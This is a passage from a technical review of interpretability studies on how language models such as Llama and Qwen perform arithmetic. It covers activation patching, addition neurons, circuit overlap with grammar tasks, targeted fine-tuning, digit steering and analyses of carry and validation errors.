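The repair shows that a small set of neurons, chosen because they matter in all three formats, can override everything else that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. This helps locate where the answer gets written, but it doesn't explain why the model went wrong.

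### What month is six months after August?

A patch can't transfer a finished answer between two prompts that need different kinds of answer. Feucht and colleagues used this in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, some of which this report has already cited as evidence for the helix.

In work presented at ICML in 2026, Feucht and colleagues argue that the model finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, but they argue that it doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round.

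They first had to find where the residual stream holds the sum. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the stream and patches only the part of the vector that lies along them. If $h_o$ is the stream in the original prompt, $h_c$ is the stream in the counterfactual prompt and the columns of $R$ are the learned directions, the patched stream is

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

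Patching leaves everything outside these directions unchanged, and the search is for directions that change the answer in the intended way. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, two months after October. With eight directions out of 4,096, patching the starting month just before MLP layer 18 worked for 93.4% of new pairs, and patching the result just after that layer worked for 85.2%.

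The main test patched the result of one task into another. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should give February, and the model gave that answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching. Patching the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition, made the model answer 14. Across all pairs, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

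This is much stronger evidence of a shared calculation than the repair experiment. If the model had already worked out February by layer 18 of the months prompt, the addition prompt should have received a month, or perhaps a 2. The model never answered the addition prompt with a month. Months prompts with sums of 3 and 15 also gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. The search learned the directions for each task separately, without any pairs of prompts from different tasks, so it couldn't have learned to turn months into sums.

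Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt sometimes produces 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small. The patch would then carry no information that the hundreds digit should be empty.

The model's mistakes also fit a two-step calculation. Llama 3.1 8B is always right when the sum stays within the year, as in three months after June, but its accuracy falls to 55.0% when the sum goes past December. If the model worked on a circle, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step. Hours show the same pattern (100% and 60.6%), and so do weekdays (95.2% and 64.9%). Some of the drop may come from larger offsets, since the questions go up to 24 months. But even when the model answers a months question wrongly, the patch into an addition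 reveals the right sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of cases.

The final step, from 14 to February, remains unexplained. The model is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't make this step with a general method for finding remainders. The circle doesn't seem to help with the addition, because probes can't reliably find the answer's place on it at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

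The evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months. The patches between weekdays and addition work only if Monday counts as 5, an offset the team chose after seeing the results. In another experiment, where they steered the model towards a particular sum, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons for four tasks

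The team found the 28 neurons in layer 18 by scoring each neuron on how much of its output vector lies along the directions for the result of an addition. They set the threshold by eye at 0.4; a random vector would score about 0.06. The same search found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

The team tested the neurons by setting either those neurons or all the others in layer 18's MLP to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent for offsets of up to one full cycle.

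| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

All four tasks clearly depend on these 28 neurons, including weekdays, where the patching was hardest to interpret. "Only the 28 kept" refers to a single layer, since the other 31 MLP layers were intact in every test. The accuracy that remains after zeroing the 28 neurons shows that other parts of the model contribute to the answer.

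Two of the neurons show that the model treats months as numbers. One is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd number, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even number. Setting both to zero moves probability from the right month to the months just before and after it, whose numbers have the wrong parity.

The two values that each neuron multiplies depend on the operands somewhat differently across tasks. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one value mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. On plain additions, both values depend on both operands. The operands are also harder to separate in the residual stream just before layer 18, where patching one of them works only about 62% of the time. The inputs to these same neurons may therefore differ between tasks, as they seem to between symbols and code.

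The results are weaker for longer questions. On a question about a birthday some months away, the intact model got only 50.8% right, and setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered this to 34.1%. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39.5% in the intact model, 23.0% without the neurons and 20.3% with only these neurons left in the layer, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much as the 28 neurons.

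Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a shorter account of the work, calls this part of the model an "addition module". The name fits the tests, which covered one model counting forwards. The team didn't test counting backwards, such as finding the month four months before July, so it is unknown whether the same neurons also handle subtraction.

### Arithmetic and grammar

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examines whether arithmetic shares components with tasks that, unlike problems about months, involve no calculation. The question comes from neuroscience, since some people with severely impaired grammar can still calculate. The study compared circuits for ten tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3 (8B, 4B and 1.7B), using 500 pairs of prompts for each task.

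Seven of the tasks illustrate the design. The last column gives the first token of each answer, which is the only part scored.

| Task | Prompt | Full answer | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, numerals | The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is | 27 | 27 |
| Calculation, number words | The answer to two times twelve plus three equals is | twenty-seven | twenty |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 12 + 3 is | two times twelve plus three | two |
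| Order of operations | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 | 2 |
| Subject and verb | The keys on the cabinet | are | are |
| Gender of a pronoun | The mother cried because | she | she |
| Naming a category | roses, and other | flower | flower |

The other three tasks are turning the spelled-out form back into numerals, finding the head word of a phrase in a short sentence, and solving word problems from GSM-Plus, a modified version of GSM8K.

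These circuits consist of connections between heads and MLP layers. Kisako and colleagues scored the connections with a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points, five in their case, between the corrupted and the clean input. In the earlier example with $M = a^2$, averaging over five points raises the estimate from 4 to 7.2, close to the true effect of 8. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the largest scores as the circuit.

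They compared the circuits in two ways. The first is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Two circuits of the same size that share half their connections score only 0.33. The scores were generally low, but they were relatively high for calculation in numerals and in number words, and for the two spelling tasks.

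The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, tests how well the circuit from one task supports another. The model runs task $A$ with only the connections in task $B$'s circuit intact, while all other connections carry activations from a corrupted prompt of task $A$. The scale is the same as for ordinary faithfulness, though scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The table below shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the source of the circuit in the first column and the task it had to support in the others.

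| Circuit from | Calculation, numerals | Calculation, words | Spelling out | Subject and verb | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, numerals | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Calculation, words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Subject and verb | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| Pronoun | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
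| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The evidence is clearest for numerals and number words, which use much the same circuit. The circuit found using numerals scores 0.48 on number words, compared with 0.51 for the circuit found using number words themselves. In Qwen3 8B, the corresponding scores are 0.53 and 0.57. These results extend earlier evidence from GPT-J, where numerals and number words shared half of the most important dimensions in one late layer.

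Kisako and colleagues also conclude that spelling out an expression uses a different circuit from calculating it, although the input is the same. The table only partly supports this. The calculation circuit scores less than half as high as the spelling circuit on spelling, but the spelling circuit scores 0.41 on calculation, which is 71% of the calculation circuit's score (80% in Qwen3 8B).

The scoring of the first token helps explain this. The model only has to copy the first operand to get the first word of "two times twelve plus three" right. Calculation also needs that operand, so a circuit that delivers it should be of some use, but a copying circuit doesn't need the late steps that turn operands into a result. The comparison is therefore close to Stolfo and colleagues' contrast between calculating a number and retrieving one.

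The circuits for grammar and word meaning also help with calculation more than the calculation circuit helps with their tasks. The calculation circuit does almost nothing for pronouns or categories, and on subjects and verbs it reaches 16% of the score of that task's own circuit. The three circuits for grammar and word meaning reach 29% to 59% of the calculation circuit's score on calculation. In Qwen3 8B they reach 38% to 48%, and in Gemma 2 2B only 5% to 22%.

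It is hard to say how much of this is real sharing, because the study doesn't give scores for random circuits of the same size. Results on the order-of-operations task suggest that some of it isn't. In Llama 3.1 8B, eight of the nine circuits from other tasks score between 0.40 and 0.45 on that task, including the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she". The pronoun circuit is unlikely to encode the rule that multiplication comes before addition, so almost any circuit may score about 0.4 on this task. The calculation circuit scores only 0.58 on calculation itself, which means that it leaves out a good part of what the model uses.

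Kisako and colleagues also tried circuits of different sizes. Doubling them to 5% of the connections in Qwen3 8B left the broad pattern unchanged. Using the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on its own task made arithmetic and grammar look more separate, and made the spelling circuits less useful for calculation. But spelling passes 0.85 with fewer than 2.5% of the connections and calculation needs more, so this version compares a small circuit with a larger one, and smaller circuits usually transfer less.

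The circuit for finding which operation comes first in an arithmetic expression did not work well for finding which words belong together in a sentence, or vice versa. Both tasks involve nested structure, so a model could in principle use the same parts for both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order-of-operations circuit scored 0.26 on sentences, compared with 0.75 for the sentence circuit. The sentence circuit scored 0.12 on the order of operations, compared with 0.51 for the circuit for that task. The order-of-operations circuit wasn't much use for calculation either. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not work out which operation comes first as a separate step, and may compute several terms at once.

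The GSM-Plus results are weak evidence about word problems. Llama 3.1 8B answers only 11.4% of the problems correctly, and Qwen3 8B 36.8%, so these circuits mostly reflect how the models fail. In Llama, the spelling circuit supports GSM-Plus better than the calculation circuit does (0.69 versus 0.60), which suggests that the score depends largely on copying numbers from the text. The word problems in the comparison of symbols, code and stories are better evidence because the team kept only those the model solves.

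The models also differ in how they group the tasks. When Kisako and colleagues sorted the circuits by the tasks they support, the trees for Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The tree for Llama 3.1 8B correlated with the others at only 0.45 to 0.59. Scoring Qwen3 8B on whole answers instead of first tokens changed most of the results only slightly, though the circuits were still identified using the first token.

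Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with few connections in common aren't necessarily independent, since a few influential connections may support several tasks. For example, calculation and spelling could both depend on a head that brings numbers to the last position, even though that head would add almost nothing to the overlap between their circuits.

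## What tuning or editing the located parts achieves

If a model uses the same attention heads for plain sums and word problems, training only those heads might improve its mathematics without affecting its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the heads they located in LLaMA 2. The model improved about as much as when they trained all its parameters, and it kept the general knowledge that full training damaged.

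It is much less clear that the choice of heads contributed to this, because the study didn't train a random set of heads for comparison. Other experiments suggest that knowing where arithmetic happens is more useful for identifying which parts of a model must be kept than for choosing which parts to train.

### Training 32 heads

Zhang and colleagues tuned only the 32 heads with the largest effects. In LLaMA 2 7B, these heads have 67 million parameters, about 1% of the total. They trained the heads on data from four sets of math word problems (GSM8K, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP) and used two general benchmarks, MMLU and CSQA, to measure side effects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

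| Model and training | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| 7B, all parameters | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| 7B, 32 heads | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| 13B, none | 28.7 | 33.7 | 76.6 | 45.7 | 54.8 | 67.3 |
| 13B, all parameters | 44.6 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
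| 13B, 32 heads | 46.3 | 61.1 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

Training the heads gave better results than full training on every benchmark except AddSub, in both models. It was also more than three times as fast.

The team then varied the number of heads in the 7B model and added the MLP layers with the largest effects.

| Parts trained | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 0.017 | 25.4 | 45.1 |
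| 16 heads | 0.033 | 26.5 | 45.8 |
| 32 heads | 0.067 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 48 heads | 0.101 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 64 heads | 0.134 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads, 1 MLP layer | 0.202 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| 32 heads, 2 MLP layers | 0.338 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| 32 heads, 3 MLP layers | 0.473 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads, 6 MLP layers | 0.879 | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| 32 heads, all MLP layers | 4.396 | 29.2 | 43.9 |

GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Eight heads were enough for most of the gain.

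The last row gives reason to doubt the full-training baseline. Training the 32 heads and all the MLP layers changes about two thirds of the model and gives 29.2% on GSM8K, while training the whole model gives only 24.6%. It seems unlikely that training the remaining third would do that much harm by itself. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both, including a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the best learning rate often depends on how many parameters are being trained, so the settings may have suited full training poorly.

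They also multiplied the gradient by $H/h$ when they trained $h$ of the $H$ heads in a layer, so a head trained alone in a layer of 32 had its gradient multiplied by 32. With the plain gradient descent in their pseudocode, that head takes steps 32 times as large as it would in full training, though an optimiser such as Adam would largely cancel this. The two methods may therefore differ in step size as well as in which parameters they change.

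### Would any 32 heads do?

The study tested random heads in its knockout experiment but not in its training experiments. Training 32 random heads might also have raised GSM8K accuracy, since the model trained on problems from the same four datasets and could have learned how their solutions usually look. It might have preserved MMLU accuracy too, because changing only 1% of a model's parameters is less likely to overwrite its existing knowledge. The second table fits this explanation fairly well, since MMLU accuracy fell steadily as the team trained more MLP layers. The run with eight heads doesn't fit, because it changed fewer parameters than the run with 32 but scored lower on MMLU, though only by 1.3 points.

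*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a control for knockouts that would also suit this experiment. It replaces every chosen head with another from the same layer and repeats the draw 1,000 times. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model that many times would be impractical, but even five draws would show whether heads like 12.22 respond to training better than other heads in the same layer.

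*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) comes closest to supplying the missing comparison, though for layers instead of heads. It uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so a low rank $r$ means few new parameters. The study's method, CircuitLoRA, uses a higher rank in five layers that circuit analysis marks as critical. In one setting the rank is 32 in those layers and 8 elsewhere. The control uses the same ranks but applies the higher one to five randomly chosen layers.

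CircuitLoRA beat both this control and ordinary LoRA on all five tasks, which included addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, and least common multiples. The scores are averages over five runs. This is decent evidence that the choice of layers matters, but the five random layers may also be earlier or later in the network than the critical ones. The single-layer LoRA experiments below show that position alone can make a large difference.

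### Learning rates that follow the causal effect

A cut-off at 32 heads treats the 32nd head as fully relevant and the 33rd as irrelevant. *Memory or Reasoning?* proposes a more gradual method called Causal Effect Driven Fine-tuning (CEDF), which trains every component but at different speeds. If $s_g$ is the estimated causal effect of component $g$, an attention head or MLP layer, its learning rate is

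$$lr_g = lr_0 \times \frac{s_g - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}}$$

where $lr_0$ is the learning rate for full training. The component with the highest score trains at the full rate and the one with the lowest doesn't train at all. The formula has an odd consequence when some scores are negative. With scores of 4, 0 and −2, the rates are 100%, 33% and 0% of $lr_0$, so a component with no effect still trains at a third of the full speed.

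The models were trained on expressions with two or three operations, such as (7 − 2) + (3 − 1), and tested on longer ones. Every operand, intermediate result and answer was a single digit, so guessing would get about 10% right. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 1.5B, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
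| None | 45 | 29 | 18 | 15 |
| All parameters, one rate | 77 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Key components only | 82 | 55 | 32 | 24 |
| CEDF | 86 | 64 | 45 | 33 |

"Key components only", the method of Zhang and colleagues, again did slightly better than full training. CEDF also beat full training in two other Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 93% on four operations, compared with 74% for full training, but on seven operations the scores were 29% and 26%.

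CEDF never trains a component faster than full training does, and it trains nearly all of them more slowly, so its advantage might come from slower training. The study's results at other learning rates make it unlikely that a uniformly lower rate would do as well. Cutting the rate for full training to a fifth gave 73%, 52%, 33% and 25% on the four test sets, still well below CEDF at the original rate. Doubling the rate brought full training down to 11–12%, about the level of guessing, while CEDF still got 69% on four operations.

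But very uneven learning rates could help no matter which components get the high ones. Shuffling the scores among the components would test this while keeping the same mix of rates, but the study didn't include such a run. The test sets also cover only arithmetic, so they don't measure whether CEDF protects other abilities.

### The best layers to train come before the located heads

Yu and Ananiadou fine-tuned Llama 7B 32 times on two-digit arithmetic, adding LoRA to the attention of a different layer each time. They used 18,000 training examples and chose the best of three learning rates. The intact model got 63.0% of the test questions right. (This is lower than in their knockout experiments because the new questions included negative answers such as 3 − 5 = −2, which the model handles poorly.)

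Every fine-tuned model improved, but training worked best in layers earlier than those containing the five arithmetic heads whose removal did the most damage (layers 14 to 17). Applying LoRA to any one of layers 1 to 9 raised accuracy to about 90%. From layer 10 onwards, the later the trained layer, the lower the accuracy.

Yu and Ananiadou attribute the gains to the later neurons that support the answer. On average, the top neurons became more active after training.

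| Layer with LoRA | Top 50 neurons | Top 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | +42% | +59% |
| 10–16 | +29% | +53% |
| 17–30 | +2% | +28% |

This fits the idea that a change in an early layer has more opportunity to affect the neurons that write the answer, but that isn't the whole explanation. For "3 + 5 =", LoRA in layer 9 nearly doubled the activation of neuron 7164 in layer 25, from 8.4 to 16.1. But it lowered the activation of neuron 3696 in layer 28, which promotes "8" most strongly in the intact model, from 6.2 to 3.6. Training early layers may also help in ways largely unrelated to the located calculation, for instance by teaching the model when to write a minus sign.

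### Deciding which neurons to keep

Yu and Ananiadou's pruning experiment includes a random control. They used comparative neuron analysis to find the 500 most important neurons for each one-digit problem, comparing the original model with the version that had LoRA in layer 9. They then removed all the other neurons from layers 17 to 31, which left about 5%, and fine-tuned the pruned model with LoRA in layer 9.

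| Model | Accuracy on two-digit problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% |
| LoRA, no pruning | 89.3% |
| LoRA, located neurons kept | 82.3% |
| LoRA, same number of random neurons kept | 17.1% |

The 65-point gap is far too large for the number of parameters to explain, so locating the neurons clearly helped, even though they were located using one-digit problems and tested on two-digit ones. A stricter control would keep neurons that matter for copying numbers, since a model left with random neurons may barely be able to write a number. The test covered only arithmetic, so the result does not show that the pruned model is useful for anything else.

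### Steering one digit of the answer

Researchers can also use located neurons to control a particular answer. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to change single digits in Llama 3 8B's sums, such as changing its answer to "120 + 16 =" from 136 to 137. They used patching to locate 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31. Zeroing these neurons cut addition accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas accuracy was 92.1% after zeroing 320 random neurons.

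Du and colleagues next had to find which of the 320 neurons mattered for each digit. The matching test of Nikankin and colleagues linked only 66 of them to a rule about a digit of the answer, so Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from the activations of all 320. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.

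To turn a final 6 into a 7, researchers set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. This kind of change worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit.

The success rate depended strongly on the pair of digits. These are the results for sums that originally ended in 0.

| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
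|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.6% | 95.2% | 89.1% | 29.9% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 93.4% |

Du and colleagues suggest a link to the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. The change from 0 to 9 supports this, since the two digits are far apart on a line but adjacent on a circle with period 10. The hardest changes from 0 are to digits on or near the opposite side of that circle.

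The experiment is good evidence that the neurons influence particular digits, but it doesn't make the model better at addition. The weights stay the same, and the experimenter has to choose the new digit, so correcting a mistake this way requires already knowing the right answer.

### Does location predict where editing works?

Research on factual knowledge gives a reason to doubt that the best place to edit a model is where it seems to store the information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, such as which country a university is in. They used causal tracing to find which MLP layers carried each fact. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the clean activations around one layer and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used a method called ROME to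 edit the weights of a single layer so that the model would give a false answer.

Tracing effects barely helped predict where edits would succeed. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

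These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others.

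The LoRA results for Llama 7B look like a similar case in arithmetic, since training worked best several layers before the heads whose removal did the most damage. The parallel is loose because Hase and colleagues compared the location of each fact with the success of editing that same fact, whereas the LoRA experiment compares average accuracy across layers.

Location could matter more for arithmetic than for editing facts. An edit that changes a fact only has to make one subject lead to one new answer, while training that improves addition has to help with thousands of pairs of numbers, including pairs the model hasn't seen. The trained part therefore needs access to the operands or must affect another part that has it. This rules out some places but leaves many, including all the early layers.

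Hase and colleagues also warn against using a successful edit to confirm a claim about location, because the same edit might work just as well elsewhere. By that reasoning, the gains from training 32 heads don't confirm that Zhang and colleagues found the right heads. A closer equivalent of the factual test would be to train heads one at a time in a small model and check whether training those with larger patching effects produces larger gains than training other heads in the same layer.

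## What the located parts show about wrong answers

A language model can get a word problem wrong by misreading it, failing to bring a number to the last position or miscalculating, and then fail to detect the mistake. The located parts suggest where to look for each kind of failure. But researchers found most of these parts using problems that the models solve correctly, so there is less evidence about errors than about correct answers. The evidence about errors is best for calculating and checking, and no one seems to have counted how often a number fails to reach the last position.

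### Misreading and miscalculating

To separate these two, *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives models the same problems in four forms. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes.

| Test | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The word problem | 10 |
| Calculation | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
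| Expression with numbers | The word problem | 12 × (50/60) |
| Expression with letters | The same problem with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When answering GSM8K problems without written working, they made fewer mistakes in writing the expression than in calculating its value. They then answered again with written working, often called chain of thought (the "CoT" of the title). This table shows their gains in percentage points.

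| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Showing their working helped the models much more with calculation than with finding the expression. Without it, Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8% of the letter expressions right and Llama 3 8B got 45.7%, so the difference isn't because the models had already mastered the expressions.

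Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation is overwhelmingly the bottleneck. That seems right for GSM8K problems answered immediately, but comparing calculation with writing an expression favours the expression. A model writes an expression over many tokens, with a separate pass through the network for each, whereas it has to do several calculations before it writes the first digit of an answer. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, the models often did better at calculation than at writing the expression. The bottleneck is therefore doing several calculations at once, which the single sums in most circuit studies don't require.

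Llama 3 8B also seems to fail the letter test on some problems it reads correctly. Its score on the original problems rose by 64.8 points when it wrote out its working, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them, but it wrote the right letter expression for only 56.7%. It presumably understood most of the problems it solved, although Cheng and colleagues note that it may have seen some of them during training.

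### Where the operation and the numbers arrive

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two skills inside the models, using short word problems made from 1,200 templates. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, they patched activations from the last position of a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. Which answer gained support depended on the layer they patched.

| Layer patched | Answer that gains support | What the patch seems to transfer |
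|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 18, from 11 + 7 | The operation |
| 15–16 | 8, from 5 + 3 | The operation and increasingly the numbers |
| 18 | 8, almost with certainty | Everything needed for the answer |

The operation also transferred between unrelated stories and from problems written with letters, which contain no numbers to transfer. These transfers are better evidence for a movable "add" or "subtract" signal than the tests of single heads, since Quirke's 2026 study found no head that cleanly transferred an operation. Patching a whole layer may work better because it includes what many heads have contributed.

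The layers agree well with earlier results. Layers 15 and 16 also bring in the operands of plain expressions, and Feucht and colleagues located the addition step of Llama 3.1 8B in layer 18. The operation arrives at layer 13, which fits the damage from blocking that layer's attention in *All for One*.

These results suggest a way to diagnose individual mistakes. When the model gets a problem wrong, researchers could patch layers 13 and 14 with activations from a problem that requires the same operation but has different numbers. If the answer becomes correct, the model had probably identified the wrong operation. Cheng and colleagues didn't try this, and the repairs of failures across formats can't show which stage failed.

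Reading or moving the numbers may cause more errors than the GSM8K results imply. Llama 3 8B solved only 16.5% of Cheng and colleagues' two-operation word problems, but it averaged 74% on the plain expressions in *All for One*, which use the same four combinations of plus and minus. The prompts and number ranges differ, and the model version may too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the word-problem failures begin before the calculation.

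For plain sums, missing operands seem a less likely cause of wrong answers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at the "=" of three-digit additions. At layer 5, the probes identified each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. They were apparently tested on the same data used for detecting errors, where about half of the model's answers are wrong. If a missing operand had caused most of those errors, the probes should have done much worse. But a probe can read a number that later layers fail to use, so the result doesn't rule out a fault in moving the operands.

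### Carries that cross several columns

Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of about 320,000 three-digit additions wrong (1.04%). All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, while only 16% had the wrong units digit. Since Gemma writes the hundreds digit first, mishandled carries from the tens column are a likely cause. Sorting the errors by whether the tens column produces a carry would be a simple test.

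Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, studied carries in small transformers that they trained only on arithmetic. They describe a method that works from left to right. Each column first gets a provisional carry $ST_n$, based only on its own two digits $D_n$ and $D'_n$:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

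$U$ means uncertain, because a column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right. In the units column nothing can come in, so a sum of 9 counts as 0. (The printed formula gives 0 for every units column, which would break the method and must be a slip.)

For 445 + 555, both the hundreds and the tens are uncertain:

| Column | Sum | Provisional carry | Final carry out | Carry in | Answer digit |
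|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The carry from the hundreds becomes the thousands digit, so the answer is 1000. If the second number were 554, the units would add up to 9 and the answer would be 0999, so the last digit of the prompt determines the first digit of the answer.

An earlier one-layer model reached 99% accuracy but failed when a carry cascaded through several columns. For example, it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. This error would result if the model computed the carry into each column only from the two digits in the column to its right, ignoring any carry into that column. The same shortcut would give 0900 instead of 1000 for 445 + 555.

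Long cascades are rare in random sums. One column in ten adds up to 9, so a particular run of five such columns occurs once in 100,000 sums. Quirke and colleagues therefore added extra cascades to the training data. Their 46 models had two to four layers and handled problems with 5 to 15 digits. Of these models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. Twenty-seven of the 29 could add, and all 27 contained the parts the method requires, in an order consistent with it.

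Interventions support the claim that the models use this method. When Quirke and colleagues changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit of the answer changed. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components, each at a particular position, and replaced the rest with their averages. This preserved 94% of the model's accuracy, whereas keeping 48 random components preserved none. The chosen 48 preserved only 62% when the replacements came from other prompts instead. The models depart from the written method in one respect, because they finish resolving the carries when they write the answer digits, a few tokens after the "=".

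*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, a 2026 study of small transformers, suggests one reason cascades are hard. Each head concentrated on three adjacent digits, too few to follow a long cascade, though models with more than three heads still added effectively.

Transformers with only a few layers can learn to carry almost perfectly, which makes the architecture an unlikely reason for a large model's mistakes on short sums. The training data is a more plausible reason, since ordinary text contains few long cascades of carries. But the small models read each digit separately and learned only arithmetic, so their circuits may not exist in Llama 3, which reads 445 as one token. A shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain Llama 3 8B's errors, so it would be useful to know whether its late neurons support the right answer less on sums with cascades.

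### Checking whether the numbers match

A model that calculates correctly won't necessarily notice a wrong sum. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small models called the reasoning valid or invalid in solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples". Every sum added two single-digit numbers and had a result from 10 to 19. The mistake appeared in the equation, in the final sentence, or identically in both.

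The table gives accuracy on pairs of prompts, one with a mistake and one without. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both prompts correctly, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 0.

| Model | Mistake in the equation only | Same mistake in both places | Layers with consistency heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% | 12–13 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% | 13 of 28 |
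| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% | 4–10 of 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% | 10–16 of 32 |

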